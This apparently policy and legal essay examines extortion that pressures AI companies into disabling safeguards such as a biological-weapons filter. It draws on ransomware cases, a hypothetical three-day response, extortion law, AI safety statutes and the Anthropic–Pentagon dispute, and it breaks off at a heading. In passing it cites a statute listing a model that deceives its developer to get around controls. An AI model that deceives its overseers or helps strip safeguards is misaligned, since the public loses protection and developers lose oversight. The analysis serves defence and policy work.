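In early 2024 the BlackCat gang paralysed Change Healthcare, a company that processes prescriptions and medical claims across the United States. KrebsOnSecurity (2024) describes a payment of about $22 million to an address linked to the gang. BlackCat worked through freelance hackers, who normally received 60% to 90% of a ransom, but the gang apparently kept all of this one and shut down. The cheated hacker then announced that he still had the data, and a month later another group, RansomHub, demanded more money for it. Even if BlackCat's leaders had meant to keep their promise, they did not control every copy of the data.

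PowerSchool, which sells software to schools, paid the hackers who stole student and teacher records in December 2024 and received a video that supposedly showed them deleting the data. In May 2025 extortionists used data from the same theft to send demands to individual school districts, which had taken no part in the decision to pay.

Veeam reports that 69% of organisations that paid a ransom suffered more than one attack. Without the equivalent figure for those that refused, this doesn't show that paying caused the later attacks. A company with poor security might well pay, and might well have been hacked again even if it hadn't.

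Refusing sometimes does less harm than expected. LockBit gave Fulton County, Georgia, until 29 February 2024 to pay, then removed the county from its site that day. The county said nobody had paid. Experts told KrebsOnSecurity that LockBit was probably bluffing, because police had seized its servers and the data on them nine days earlier.

#### GMO's refusal

In October 2026 hackers broke into a service run by GMO Internet Group, a large Japanese internet company. Its customers rented Windows desktops on GMO's servers and used them for currency trading, and some soon noticed trades that they hadn't made. News On Japan's *GMO Refuses to Pay $50 Million Cyberattack Ransom* reports that the company's president disclosed the demand on his blog and said that GMO would not pay. (IBTimes UK's *Japan's GMO Internet Group Faces Daily Leak Threats After Refusing Ransom* (2026) gives the sum as only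 $1 million.)

GMO refused to pay, reasoning that payment couldn't guarantee the data's deletion or prevent its misuse, according to CBINEWS's *日本云桌面服务遭入侵，GMO拒付5000万美元赎金并请求封禁自家入口* (2026). It then made the unusual request that trading companies block orders from its own service and end all open sessions. This hurt GMO's business but made the stolen passwords much less useful. The company also promised to cover customers' trading losses.

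GMO couldn't do the same for personal information. The Thai news site RYT9 (2026) reports that the hackers published some customer data on 27 October and that their site was offline by the next day. Tokyo police were protecting a customer whose details had apparently appeared there. GMO's president admitted that the company's own security testers had pointed out weaknesses beforehand and that it had acted too slowly. GMO was probably right to refuse, since promises to delete stolen data are unreliable, but the refusal put a customer in danger, partly because of GMO's own failure.

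#### Banning payments

Some governments have tried to take the decision away from victims by banning payment. Jenkins writes that Italy and Colombia outlawed kidnap ransoms for a while with little apparent effect, and that a ban may drive negotiations underground and turn frightened relatives into criminals. In 2021 North Carolina barred its public agencies from paying ransomware attackers or negotiating with them, and in 2022 Florida barred its agencies from paying. There is no good public evidence that attacks on those agencies fell as a result. Many criminals attack whatever system they can get into and may not know which state's rules apply.

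A wider ban might work better because criminals would hear about it. In July 2025 the British government announced plans to stop public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure from paying. Such bodies often pay when they are allowed to; Sophos found that 72% of state and local governments with encrypted data did. But a ban would leave some unable to restore a water supply or a hospital's records quickly.

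### What carries over to a demand for a product change

The evidence that criminals break promises applies almost completely to these demands, because a company that drops a safeguard gets the same promise as one that pays. The finding that most victims can refuse and survive also largely applies, although those victims were mainly protecting their money and reputation.

Evidence from ransomware also suggests that secret concessions can become public. Several organisations paid the Silent Ransom Group, a gang that targets law firms, specifically to keep their cases private, but Coveware reports that they were identifiable from the gang's leaked internal chats. An AI company that secretly exempted an attacker's account from its filters would run the same risk, and that concession would look worse than a payment if it leaked.

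The 64% to 87% that Brandt and his colleagues estimated applies to terrorists choosing hostages, and nobody knows how large the deterrent effect would be for hackers choosing AI companies. One of the mechanisms is also weaker, because a ransom finances the next attack, while a looser filter does so only if the attacker uses the model to commit crimes. Jenkins objects to releasing prisoners because it frees dangerous people and lets hostage-takers make decisions that belong to elected officials. Dropping a safeguard against weapons is more like releasing prisoners than paying a ransom, because it also endangers the public and lets extortionists make a decision that isn't theirs to make.

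A safeguard is harder to negotiate over than a ransom. Victims routinely talk a ransom down, but partly disabling a biological-weapons filter may be nearly as dangerous as removing it. A company might offer money instead, which would usually be less harmful to outsiders. Attackers might accept, since BlackCat and Lapsus$ both seem to have wanted money before anything else. But if it became known that companies pay to avoid frightening product demands, more ransomware gangs would start making them.

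### The first three days of a hypothetical case

At nine on a Monday morning, an AI company receives an email with 200 real customer conversations attached. The sender claims to have four million and threatens to publish them at nine on Thursday unless the company switches off its biological-weapons filter for all users. The email also gives the home addresses of two engineers who work on the filter.

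Published advice covers much of what the company should do. The main sources are the *#StopRansomware Guide* from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and guidance for victims from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Below, "guidance" marks steps that follow such advice, and "inference" marks steps that follow from what is unusual about this demand.

#### Monday

The security team moves its discussion to phones and accounts that the attacker can't have reached (guidance). It saves copies of the affected systems and logs before anyone cleans them up (guidance). It also blocks every change that would loosen a safeguard, except a return to a recently approved version (inference).

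One person runs the response, and a small group from security, legal, communications and the safeguards team advises the chief executive (guidance). The chief executive can decide how to reply, what to publish and how much to spend, but cannot switch off this filter, because the board ruled that out in a written policy long before the email arrived (inference). Anyone whose family is under threat leaves the group, for their own sake as much as the company's (inference).

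The team compares the 200 conversations with the company's records to see whether they are genuine and when they were copied (guidance). It looks for the route the attacker used and checks whether it is still open (guidance). It tests whether the attacker could access the filter directly, since someone with that access wouldn't need to demand its removal (inference).

The company calls the police or the FBI the same day (guidance) and has its lawyers work out the reporting deadlines. It also tells the government office that deals with biological threats (inference), because the thief may want to make a pathogen or may be working for somebody who does.

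Within the first hour, someone tells the two engineers about the threat directly, not by email. The company offers them and their families a hotel and guards (inference). Local police receive their addresses and a warning about swatting, as American agencies advise for people at risk (guidance). The engineers also lose their power to approve filter changes until the case is over (inference). The company tells the attacker this so that the attacker has nothing to gain by frightening them.

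#### Tuesday

By now the team knows the conversations came from an analytics supplier's account. It cancels that account's keys and searches for similar accounts (guidance).

The company then tries to make the stolen files less harmful. People paste passwords and access keys into chatbots, so it runs a program over the affected conversations to find them and asks users and service providers to cancel them. This step is inference, though GMO's appeal to trading companies is a precedent. A second search looks for people whom publication could put in physical danger, such as someone planning to leave a violent partner. This step is also inference, and it is uncomfortable because the company is searching private conversations. It should let software do the first pass, limit who reads the results and record each access.

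A trained negotiator, working with the police, sends the first reply (guidance). The negotiator asks for more time and for proof that the attacker has all four million conversations. The negotiator promises nothing about the filter and doesn't claim that engineers are working on the change (inference). That claim might gain a day, but the attacker can test the filter at any moment.

The company should be wary of letting the attacker's test questions through with false answers, unless the police have reasons to try it. Wrong answers about pathogens can still contain useful information.

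#### Wednesday

The company contacts the people in greatest danger privately, before any announcement, and offers them practical help (inference). It then tells the other affected customers what the thief took and what they should do, and publishes a statement (guidance).

Whether the statement should mention the demand is a matter of judgement. Leaving it out denies the attacker some publicity, but the attacker can reveal the demand on Thursday. It is probably better to say briefly that criminals asked the company to weaken a safeguard and that every safeguard remains in place, without naming the filter (inference). That public statement would make it much harder for anyone involved to give in quietly. The company should also ask hosting companies to be ready to take down leaked files, which may slow their spread by a few days.

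Before the deadline, the chief executive records the decision and its reasons (guidance). Extra staff watch the filter overnight, and the company prepares for a denial-of-service attack (inference). An attacker with little leverage may try something else, and Coveware expects some gangs to return to disrupting systems now that so few victims pay to prevent disclosure.

### When refusing endangers people the company can name

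Suppose Tuesday's search finds 300 people who could be killed if their conversations became public. The company knows their names and has spoken to some of them, whereas the people an unfiltered model might endanger are strangers, and most likely nothing will happen to them.

Thomas Schelling wrote in a 1968 essay that people will send money for an expensive operation to keep a six-year-old girl alive until Christmas, but few will be upset if a hospital decays for lack of taxes and slightly more patients die. Executives who have just talked to a terrified customer will feel the same pull toward helping one known person, and an attacker can exploit it by sending them the most pitiful conversation in the file.

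As a rough illustration with invented numbers, suppose publication gives each of the 300 a 2% chance of being killed, and warnings and police protection halve it. That makes three expected deaths if the files are published. Suppose also that the attacker has a 70% chance of publishing after a refusal and a 60% chance after a concession, a gap similar to what the insurer Resilience estimated for ransoms. Conceding then saves 0.3 lives on average.

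Suppose that a successful biological attack would kill 100,000 people. Switching off the filter causes more deaths than it prevents if it raises the chance of such an attack by more than three in a million. If the attacker's promise were completely reliable, conceding would save 2.1 lives, and the threshold would rise to 21 in a million.

Nobody can measure a risk as small as three in a million. But several AI companies have said they couldn't rule out their models giving novices meaningful help with biological weapons, and anyone who thinks the added risk is below that figure would have to explain how they know. On these figures the company should refuse, even if it could restore the filter within days.

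The same calculation can favour conceding. If the attacker wanted a looser rule on sexual content, a week without the rule would probably endanger far fewer people than publication would, and the risk to 300 people would be a good reason to comply while the police got them to safety. The case of a kidnapped child is harder. If refusal means a 50% chance that the kidnappers kill the child and a concession lowers it to 10%, conceding saves 0.4 lives on average, and the threshold for the biological filter is four in a million. A parent would switch the filter off anyway and could not be blamed for it, which is a strong reason not to give any parent that power.

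Expected deaths aren't the only consideration. The 300 trusted the company with their conversations, and it failed to keep them private, so it owes them more than it owes a stranger. Their danger is also concentrated, and many people think it worse to leave one person facing a large risk than to spread a tiny one over millions. But the victims of a biological attack would also be real people with families, and they never agreed to use the product or bear its risks. If the company conceded, it would remove their protection itself, whereas if it refused, the attacker would publish the files. The company's decisions to store the conversations and give a supplier access to them weaken that distinction.

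These special duties can justify spending a great deal of the company's own money on the 300, but they are a much weaker reason to put other people's safety at risk. At $5,000 a month for each person, guards, new housing and lost wages would cost $18 million over a year, less than Coinbase offered as a reward. A company that adopts a no-concessions policy should set that money aside beforehand, because its customers will bear the danger and had no say in the policy.

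## What the law says when the demand is not for money

When two members of Lapsus$ went on trial in London in 2023, reporters described their threat to Nvidia as a demand for money. LBC's *Jury finds teenager responsible for computer hacking spree* (2023) says the pair threatened to "release Nvidia Corporation's intellectual property on to the web" unless the company paid. Insurance Journal (2023), which carried Bloomberg's account of the trial, also calls the demand a ransom. Neither report mentions the mining limiter or the open-source drivers.

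LBC directly quotes the threat to publish but not the words about payment, so "did not pay" may be the reporter's summary rather than the indictment's wording. Prosecutors may also have relied on the request for money that the group apparently made first. *Hackers ’emptied’ victims’ accounts and tried to blackmail GTA maker, court told* (Cumiskey, 2023) quotes the prosecutor telling jurors that the hackers meant to profit "whether by blackmail or fraud", which fits a case about money.

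The jury convicted the younger defendant of blackmailing Nvidia but acquitted him of blackmailing the phone company BT. Juries don't give reasons, so the verdict doesn't show whether a demand to change a product would have been enough on its own for a conviction.

### English law requires a gain or loss of money or property

Under section 21 of the *Theft Act 1968*, blackmail is an unwarranted demand with menaces, made "with a view to gain" or with intent to cause someone a loss. The maximum sentence is 14 years. The nature of the act demanded is immaterial under the Act, so a demand for new firmware can be blackmail. However, section 34 limits gain and loss to "money or other property". The loss can be temporary and includes "not getting what one might get".

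The demand to remove the limiter would probably have qualified, because miners would have earned more from unlocked cards and the Act counts gains to people other than the blackmailer. Nvidia would also have sold fewer of its separate processors for miners. The prosecution would still have had to prove that the hackers had one of these results in mind. Their announcement that they wanted to help miners would have been useful evidence. A prosecutor who can prove a demand for money doesn't have to argue any of this, which is a good reason to build the charge around payment.

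English courts have convicted people of blackmail for demanding a change of business policy. From 2001, a campaign called Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty tried to close Huntingdon Life Sciences, an animal-testing company in Cambridge, by frightening its suppliers and their staff. The Independent's *Animal rights activists jailed for blackmail* describes hoax bombs sent to employees' homes and false claims that managers were paedophiles. The activists stopped targeting a company only when it published a "capitulation statement" promising to cut ties with Huntingdon. They targeted about 40 companies, which spent £12.6 million on repairs and extra security.

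Seven activists received prison sentences of four to 11 years in 2009. The judge accepted that they sincerely believed animal testing was wrong, but told them they were going to prison for a serious crime, not for their beliefs. The Local's *UK animal rights activist convicted in Vasella case* (2014) reports that another activist, Debbie Vincent, was later convicted over the same campaign.

The activists wanted companies to stop trading with Huntingdon, which would have cost both Huntingdon and the companies money. Under the Act, the person who loses money doesn't have to be the one who receives the threat. Parliament had also created a specific offence in 2005 of interfering with the contracts of animal-research companies. A commentary in Solicitors Journal argued that the new offence had been of very limited use, because older offences such as blackmail were "more than adequate".

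Some campaigners thought the prosecutions went too far. Corporate Watch's *Animal rights activist convicted as repression of activists in the UK intensifies* presents Vincent's case as part of a wider use of blackmail law against activists. A prosecutor quoted in Understanding Animal Research's *Activist Debbie Vincent guilty of conspiracy to blackmail* (2014) replied that the case was about intimidation, not lawful protest. The distinction is sound, but if blackmail law were broader, it would be more important for courts to draw that distinction carefully.

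#### A demand to switch off a filter

The Act covers a demand to switch off an AI model's filter less clearly. The company might lose customers and pay fines, but it would also save the cost of running the filter. English juries may infer that someone intended a result if that person knew it was virtually certain, but a loss of customers is only likely. An attacker who wanted the model's help to make a pathogen, or wanted to win a political argument, might not be seeking money or property for anyone. E-lawresources' student guide *The Law of Blackmail* notes a similar gap for sexual demands.

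Anonymous Sudan's campaign against OpenAI could have produced an odd result in England, where only one of the demands in the group's message might have counted as blackmail. Firing Tal Broda would have cost him his salary, but changing ChatGPT's answers about Palestinians wouldn't obviously have cost anyone anything.

A sincere cause would not help such a group much. The Act excuses people who believe they have reasonable grounds for the demand and that menaces are a proper way to reinforce it. But E-lawresources cites *R v Harvey* (1981) for the rule that people cannot believe a threat is proper if they know it is criminal. Attackers who threaten to take a service offline would have trouble claiming they thought doing so was legal.

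Hackers would rarely go free because of the gap in the definition of blackmail. According to the City of London Police, six of the twelve charges against Arion Kurtaj were for computer misuse, which is a crime whatever the hacker then demands. The gap matters more when someone buys stolen files and makes the threat without hacking anything.

### American federal law separates extortion from coercion

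The main federal extortion law, the Hobbs Act of 1946, defines the crime as obtaining property from another person through threats, force or abuse of public office. Using threats to force a person to act, without obtaining property, is coercion, which the Hobbs Act does not cover.

In *Scheidler v. National Organization for Women* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court applied this distinction to protesters who had disrupted abortion clinics and sometimes shut them down. The protesters' lawyer admitted that some of their conduct was criminal. The Court held that it was not extortion, because the protesters had interfered with the clinics' property without acquiring anything they could "exercise, transfer, or sell".

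The facts of *Sekhar v. United States* (2013) are closer to those of a threat against an engineer or a safety officer. Giridhar Sekhar was a managing partner at an investment firm that wanted money from New York State's pension fund. The chief lawyer for the official who ran the fund had advised against investing. The lawyer then received anonymous emails in which the sender threatened to tell his wife and the press about an alleged affair unless he recommended the investment. Investigators traced some of the emails to Sekhar's home computer.

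A jury convicted Sekhar of attempted extortion, but all nine justices agreed that the conviction was wrong. Justice Scalia, writing for six of them, said that only property that can pass from one person to another can be extorted. Sekhar wanted the lawyer to make a particular recommendation, which a blackmailer can't take away and own. The other three thought that the recommendation wasn't property at all.

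Scalia also pointed out that Congress had copied New York's definition of extortion almost word for word but had left out the state's separate crime of coercion. One of the New York coercion cases he cited, from 1933, involved defendants who had forced a shop owner to join a trade association and take down advertisements. Forcing a company to remove a safeguard looks much the same.

Under these two decisions, a demand to switch off a filter for everyone is probably not extortion under the Hobbs Act, because the attacker wouldn't receive anything transferable, even though the company would act against its will. A demand for the model's weights is more likely to qualify, since a copy can pass from the company to the attacker and then to a buyer. A defendant could argue that the company still has its own copy, but the company would have lost exclusive control of a valuable secret. An exemption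 for a single account is harder to classify, because the attacker could sell the login, but the company could describe the exemption as mere permission.

Whether the threat counts as extortion may depend on who makes it. The *Sekhar* opinion left open whether prosecutors can charge someone who gains "goodwill and customer revenues" by threatening a competitor. A rival AI company that forced another to damage its own product and then took its customers might be guilty of extortion, while a political group that made the same demand might not.

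#### The computer-fraud statute

Hackers also face section 1030 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code. Paragraph (a)(7) punishes threats sent with intent to extort "any money or other thing of value", with up to five years in prison for a first offence. It covers threats to damage a computer, which include making a system unavailable, and threats to expose information stolen from one. Lapsus$'s threatened leak and Anonymous Sudan's threatened outages are therefore both kinds of threat that the paragraph covers.

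It is less clear whether the removal of a filter is a "thing of value" that someone can extort. An unfiltered model is valuable to someone who wants to misuse it, but the statute also requires an intent to "extort". *Prosecuting Computer Crimes*, an older US Justice Department manual, equates that intent with the intent required under the Hobbs Act. It cites a 2001 case in which a hacker offered to stop attacking a company if it hired him as a security expert, but that case is little help here because he wanted a paid job.

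If courts follow the manual, they will probably apply *Sekhar* and conclude that a demand to switch off a filter for everyone isn't covered. Prosecutors could reply that "thing of value" is wider than "property". *Sekhar* also involved another statute on threats with a similar phrase, but both sides had agreed to use the Hobbs Act's definition, and the Supreme Court declined to say whether that definition applied.

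Some state laws cover demands that the Hobbs Act does not. Wisconsin State Public Defender's *Investment recommendation is not “obtainable property” for purposes of Hobbs Act prosecution* (2013) explains that Wisconsin's statute covers compelling someone to do or not do an act, so Sekhar's conduct could still have been a crime there. California's Penal Code defines extortion as obtaining property "or other consideration", meaning anything of value. That definition is broad enough to cover an account exempted from safety restrictions, and perhaps a filter switched off for everyone.

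Under section 1030, the maximum sentence for stealing information from a computer generally rises from one year to five if the theft was meant to further a crime under any state's law. Someone who stole an AI company's files to coerce it could therefore face up to five years, even though the Hobbs Act doesn't punish coercion. Prosecutors can also charge intentional damage to computers, which carries up to ten years and requires no demand. They charged the brothers accused of running Anonymous Sudan with conspiracy to damage computers, a charge that doesn't depend on what the group hoped to obtain.

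### Whether a changed product counts as a payment

Australia's Cyber Security Act 2024 also regulates victims. Businesses with an annual turnover of at least A$3 million must file a report within 72 hours of giving an extortionist a "payment or benefit" after a cyber incident. The word "benefit" would be redundant if the law covered only money, so a business that gives an extortionist an account with the safety filters turned off almost certainly has to report it.

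Switching off a filter for all users is a harder case, because the Act refers to a benefit given to the extortionist. A company could argue that it changed a public service and gave the extortionist nothing in particular. The better reading is probably that the extortionist benefits by getting what they demanded, but no court appears to have decided the point. The reporting duty also applies only if there is a cyber incident. If a gang used only threats against an engineer's family, the company could switch off the filter without having to report it under this law.

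A 2022 US law on reporting by critical infrastructure uses narrower wording. It defines a ransom payment as "money or other property or asset", which fits stolen or surrendered model weights much better than a change to a filter.

American sanctions are broader. The orders that the US Treasury uses against hackers generally forbid Americans to provide "funds, goods, or services" to or for the benefit of anyone on its sanctions list. The Treasury can impose civil penalties even on a company that didn't know whom it was dealing with. An account exempt from safety restrictions is a service, so giving one to a sanctioned gang such as Russia's Evil Corp would very likely break the rules even if no money changed hands.

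It is also unclear whether sanctions law covers switching off a filter for the public, since the sanctioned person would benefit along with everybody else. The law is hardest to apply to a demand to stop doing something. When Sony cancelled *The Interview*, for example, it gave the hackers no funds, goods or services. The Treasury's 2021 guidance on ransomware discusses payments but not changes to a product. Under that guidance, a prompt and full report to the police counts strongly in a victim's favour, so a company in doubt has a practical reason to call them before it gives anything up.

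### What the AI statutes require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, turns a company's own safety promises into legal duties. Large developers must publish a safety framework for their most powerful models and "comply with" it. A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Smaller developers of such models don't need a framework, but like large ones, they must report serious incidents and must not make misleading statements about catastrophic risks. The law doesn't cover models trained with 10^26 or fewer computing operations, however capable they are.

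SB 53 also covers only catastrophic risks, such as help with a biological weapon that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or an incident that could cause over $1 billion in damage. It would not apply if an extortionist made a company relax its rule against erotica.

Whether a company breaks the law by dropping a filter under threat depends on the wording of its framework. Switching off a filter against biological weapons would break a promise to keep that filter, but might not break a promise to maintain "appropriate" protections. This gives companies an unfortunate reason to write vague frameworks.

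Under SB 53, a company that rewrote its framework before giving in would have to publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days of any material change. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risks. If a company described a coerced change to its biological-weapons filter as a routine improvement, that could be a separate violation.

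Surprisingly, the company may not have to report the change to the state. SB 53 requires reports of "critical safety incidents", which fall into four groups:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them without permission, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A catastrophic risk leads to actual harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
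- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The list of incidents that companies must report to California does not include a company switching off its own filter, or the threat that led it to do so. The state would learn of the change only after someone had been hurt, although a warning at the start might have prevented the harm.

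New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, 2026). The final bill, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies California's list of incidents and its duty to follow a published framework, so it has the same gap. It gives companies less time to report incidents. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) notes that a new office in the state's financial regulator can make rules under the Act. Those rules might cover threats more fully.

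Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. An auditor who compared the accounts exempt from filtering with the records of who approved each exemption could find a coerced one that no incident report would reveal.

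The European Union's AI Act goes further, requiring providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, whatever their own frameworks promise. A company that drops a safeguard under threat could break the Act itself. Signatories to the EU's voluntary Code of Practice also agree to redo their risk assessment before releasing a deliberate, material change to a model. No company could do this properly for a biological-weapons filter with three days left before an attacker's deadline.

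Several general data breach laws also apply. If the stolen conversations in the earlier hypothetical case include Europeans' personal data, the company generally has 72 hours to tell a regulator, so that deadline could fall around the same time as the attacker's.

| Rule | Event that requires a report | Deadline | Whether switching off a filter under threat is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No, not until harm follows |
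| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No, not until harm follows |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious incident, including theft of weights | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Probably not, though the theft behind the threat may be |
| EU data protection law | Breach of personal data that may put people at risk | 72 hours | No, but a theft of conversations is |
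| US rules for listed companies | Cyber incident that matters to investors | Four business days after the company decides that it matters | Perhaps, if hackers broke in and the change affects the business |
| Australia's Cyber Security Act | Payment or benefit to an extortionist | 72 hours | Probably, if a cyber incident led to the demand |

### Whether duress is an excuse

SB 53 has no exception for a company acting under threat, and neither do the New York provisions on frameworks and incident reports. SB 53's one relevant exception protects reasonable statements made in good faith.

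In criminal law, duress usually requires a threat of death or serious injury. A threat to publish source code wouldn't qualify, though a threat to kill an engineer's child might. In any case, the penalties under SB 53 are civil and fall on the company, not the engineer.

The authorities could still be lenient, though a frightened executive couldn't be sure of that beforehand. Only California's attorney general can sue for a penalty under SB 53, and its size depends on how severe the violation is. The attorney general would have little reason to sue a company that switched off a filter for an hour to save a hostage, told the police at once and then turned the filter back on. The European Commission has to consider the gravity and duration of a violation when it sets a fine.

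### How a legal duty can help a company refuse

Like the secret ballot in Schelling's example, a law can help people resist threats by taking a choice away from them. An executive who tells an extortionist "I would be breaking the law, and my staff would report me" has a more believable reason to refuse than one who cites a company policy that the board could quickly change. The law also helps competitors trust each other to refuse, which matters if criminals move on to whichever company gives in.

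How much the law helps depends on the size of the penalty. In the earlier invented example, a secret exemption for one account cost the company $3.6 million over a year and avoided an expected loss of $30 million. SB 53 allows a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Even if the company were certain to pay that once, the exemption would cost $4.6 million in total, far less than the expected loss. The statute doesn't specify how to count violations. If a court counted each day as a separate one, the maximum penalty would be $365 million, and the exemption would be worthwhile only if the chance of paying it were below about 7%.

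The EU's maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, that is $300 million, and the exemption would make financial sense only if the chance of a full fine were below about 9%. The Commission has been able to impose such fines since August 2026 but has not yet done so in a case of this kind.

One objection to these laws is that they punish the victim of a crime, since a company whose files have been stolen and whose staff are in danger would also face a fine. A stronger objection is that a company that has already given in would have less reason to tell anyone if doing so exposed it to a penalty, and the police would lose the chance to investigate while the attacker was still using the model.

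A penalty for the victim can give the attacker a second threat. In November 2023 the BlackCat gang said it had broken into MeridianLink, a software company, and then filed a complaint with the US financial regulator because the company had not disclosed the attack. The four-day reporting rule the gang cited had not yet taken effect. An extortionist who had obtained an illegal exemption from a company could likewise threaten to report the company unless it granted another.

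Lawmakers could reduce this problem by punishing companies more heavily for hiding a concession than for making one. Australia's law limits how the authorities can use a company's report against it. SB 53 keeps incident reports out of public records but doesn't guarantee leniency to a company that comes forward. A better rule would require a company that weakens a safeguard against mass-casualty weapons because of a threat to report it confidentially within a day or so. It would reduce or cancel the penalty if the company reported on time and restored the safeguard. This would keep most of the pressure on companies to refuse, though some executives might give in more easily because they expect leniency.

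Employees may be the best check on a hidden concession. SB 53 forbids retaliation against certain employees who warn the attorney general or federal authorities about a serious danger or a violation of the law. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and share its reports with officers and directors every quarter. They need not share a report with an officer or director accused in it, so a chief executive who had secretly given in would not automatically see the complaint. The protection against retaliation covers only employees responsible for critical safety risks, so a support worker who approved a suspicious account and later had doubts would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

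## When a government demands that restrictions be lifted

On 24 February 2026, US Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to drop two limits on military use of its AI model Claude. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth labelled the company a risk to national security.

Unlike Lapsus$, officials may have lawful authority and a public purpose, and a company can challenge them in court. But Anthropic had to choose between removing a restriction and risking a very large loss, which is similar to the choice an extortionist forces on a company. The dispute also left a more extensive public record of emails, memos and rulings than any criminal case has.

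### Two limits on military use

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out most of the undisputed facts. The defence department used special models called Claude Gov, under looser rules than ordinary customers get. The rules allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", in which a weapon picks and attacks its target without a human decision. With both limits in force, the department gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

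That autumn the department, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026 Hegseth told officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in all the department's AI contracts.

The two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude Gov and had no technical way to stop a prohibited use, so accepting the clause would have changed the contract but not the model.

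Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) presented the company as a willing supplier and the first leading AI developer to put its models on the government's classified networks.

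The department argued that the military can't let a supplier decide which lawful operations it may carry out. Hegseth told Anthropic that his other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department. Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the negotiations, said that Anthropic's leaders had told the department in December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. If the exception really worked that way, a commander might have had to phone a company in the middle of a battle. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei assured the department that Anthropic did not object to that use.

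According to Fox News, the Pentagon's spokesman said the Pentagon wanted neither mass surveillance of Americans nor weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, the limits would rarely have restricted what it did. The two sides mainly disagreed about who would decide unclear cases, such as whether the government may buy commercial data on millions of Americans and have an AI model combine it.

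### The ultimatum and the two designations

At the February meeting, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it did not, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the department, its partners or any other agency. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs, to make Anthropic provide Claude without the limits, a threat that treated the company as indispensable rather than dangerous.

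Amodei published his refusal on 26 February. Fortune (2026) quotes Anthropic's complaint that the department's latest contract wording "made virtually no progress" on preventing the two uses. Trump posted his order at 3:47 the next afternoon, before the deadline. He gave the department and some other agencies six months to phase Claude out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic was unhelpful in the meantime. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

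Both men wrote that it was Anthropic that had tried to "strong-arm" the military, and Hegseth added that American troops would never be "held hostage" by technology companies.

The department made the designation formal on 3 March. The next morning Michael wrote to Amodei about their draft contract, "I think we are very close here," but they did not reach a deal.

Hegseth had used two laws, which led to two lawsuits. Both laws let officials exclude a supplier through which someone might tamper with government computer systems. Lawfare identified only one earlier publicly reported use of either law, in September 2025.

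| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Section 4713 of Title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose tampering counts | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What counts as tampering | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, extraction of data or other manipulation |
| Contracts a supplier can lose | Defense Department contracts | Potentially all federal contracts |
| Court | Federal trial court in California | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
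| Ruling | 27 August 2026, mainly for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the government by 2–1 |

### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled against most of them in August. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising them in public. She relied mainly on the officials' own statements. Michael wrote in the memo justifying the designation that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was acting "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press", and Hegseth had accused the company of arrogance in his post.

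The government replied that it would have judged Anthropic just as risky if the company had refused quietly. Lin didn't believe this, because the department had accepted the same two limits for two years without calling them a security risk. She also cited a government filing that said Anthropic might "preemptively and surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model in advance", regardless of what the contract allowed. She took this as an admission that the government would have punished Anthropic even if it had accepted the clause.

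Michael's memo had also warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it could not access a model after delivery. A delivered model does not change by itself, and the department and its cloud providers test each new model before using it. Lin concluded that the law was meant for covert sabotage, not for a supplier that openly insists on a contract term.

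Lin also found that the department had broken its legal duty to give Anthropic a hearing first and had not seriously considered milder measures. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth's order that military contractors stop all business with Anthropic. Lin accepted throughout that the department was free to choose a different AI supplier.

In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) of the America First Policy Institute agreed with Lin that officials can't end judicial review just by mentioning national security. But Thayer thought Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses. That criticism is fair, because Lin looked mainly for evidence of sabotage. Even if a tool's maker means no harm, people can die if the tool doesn't work when it's needed.

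### The appeals ruling

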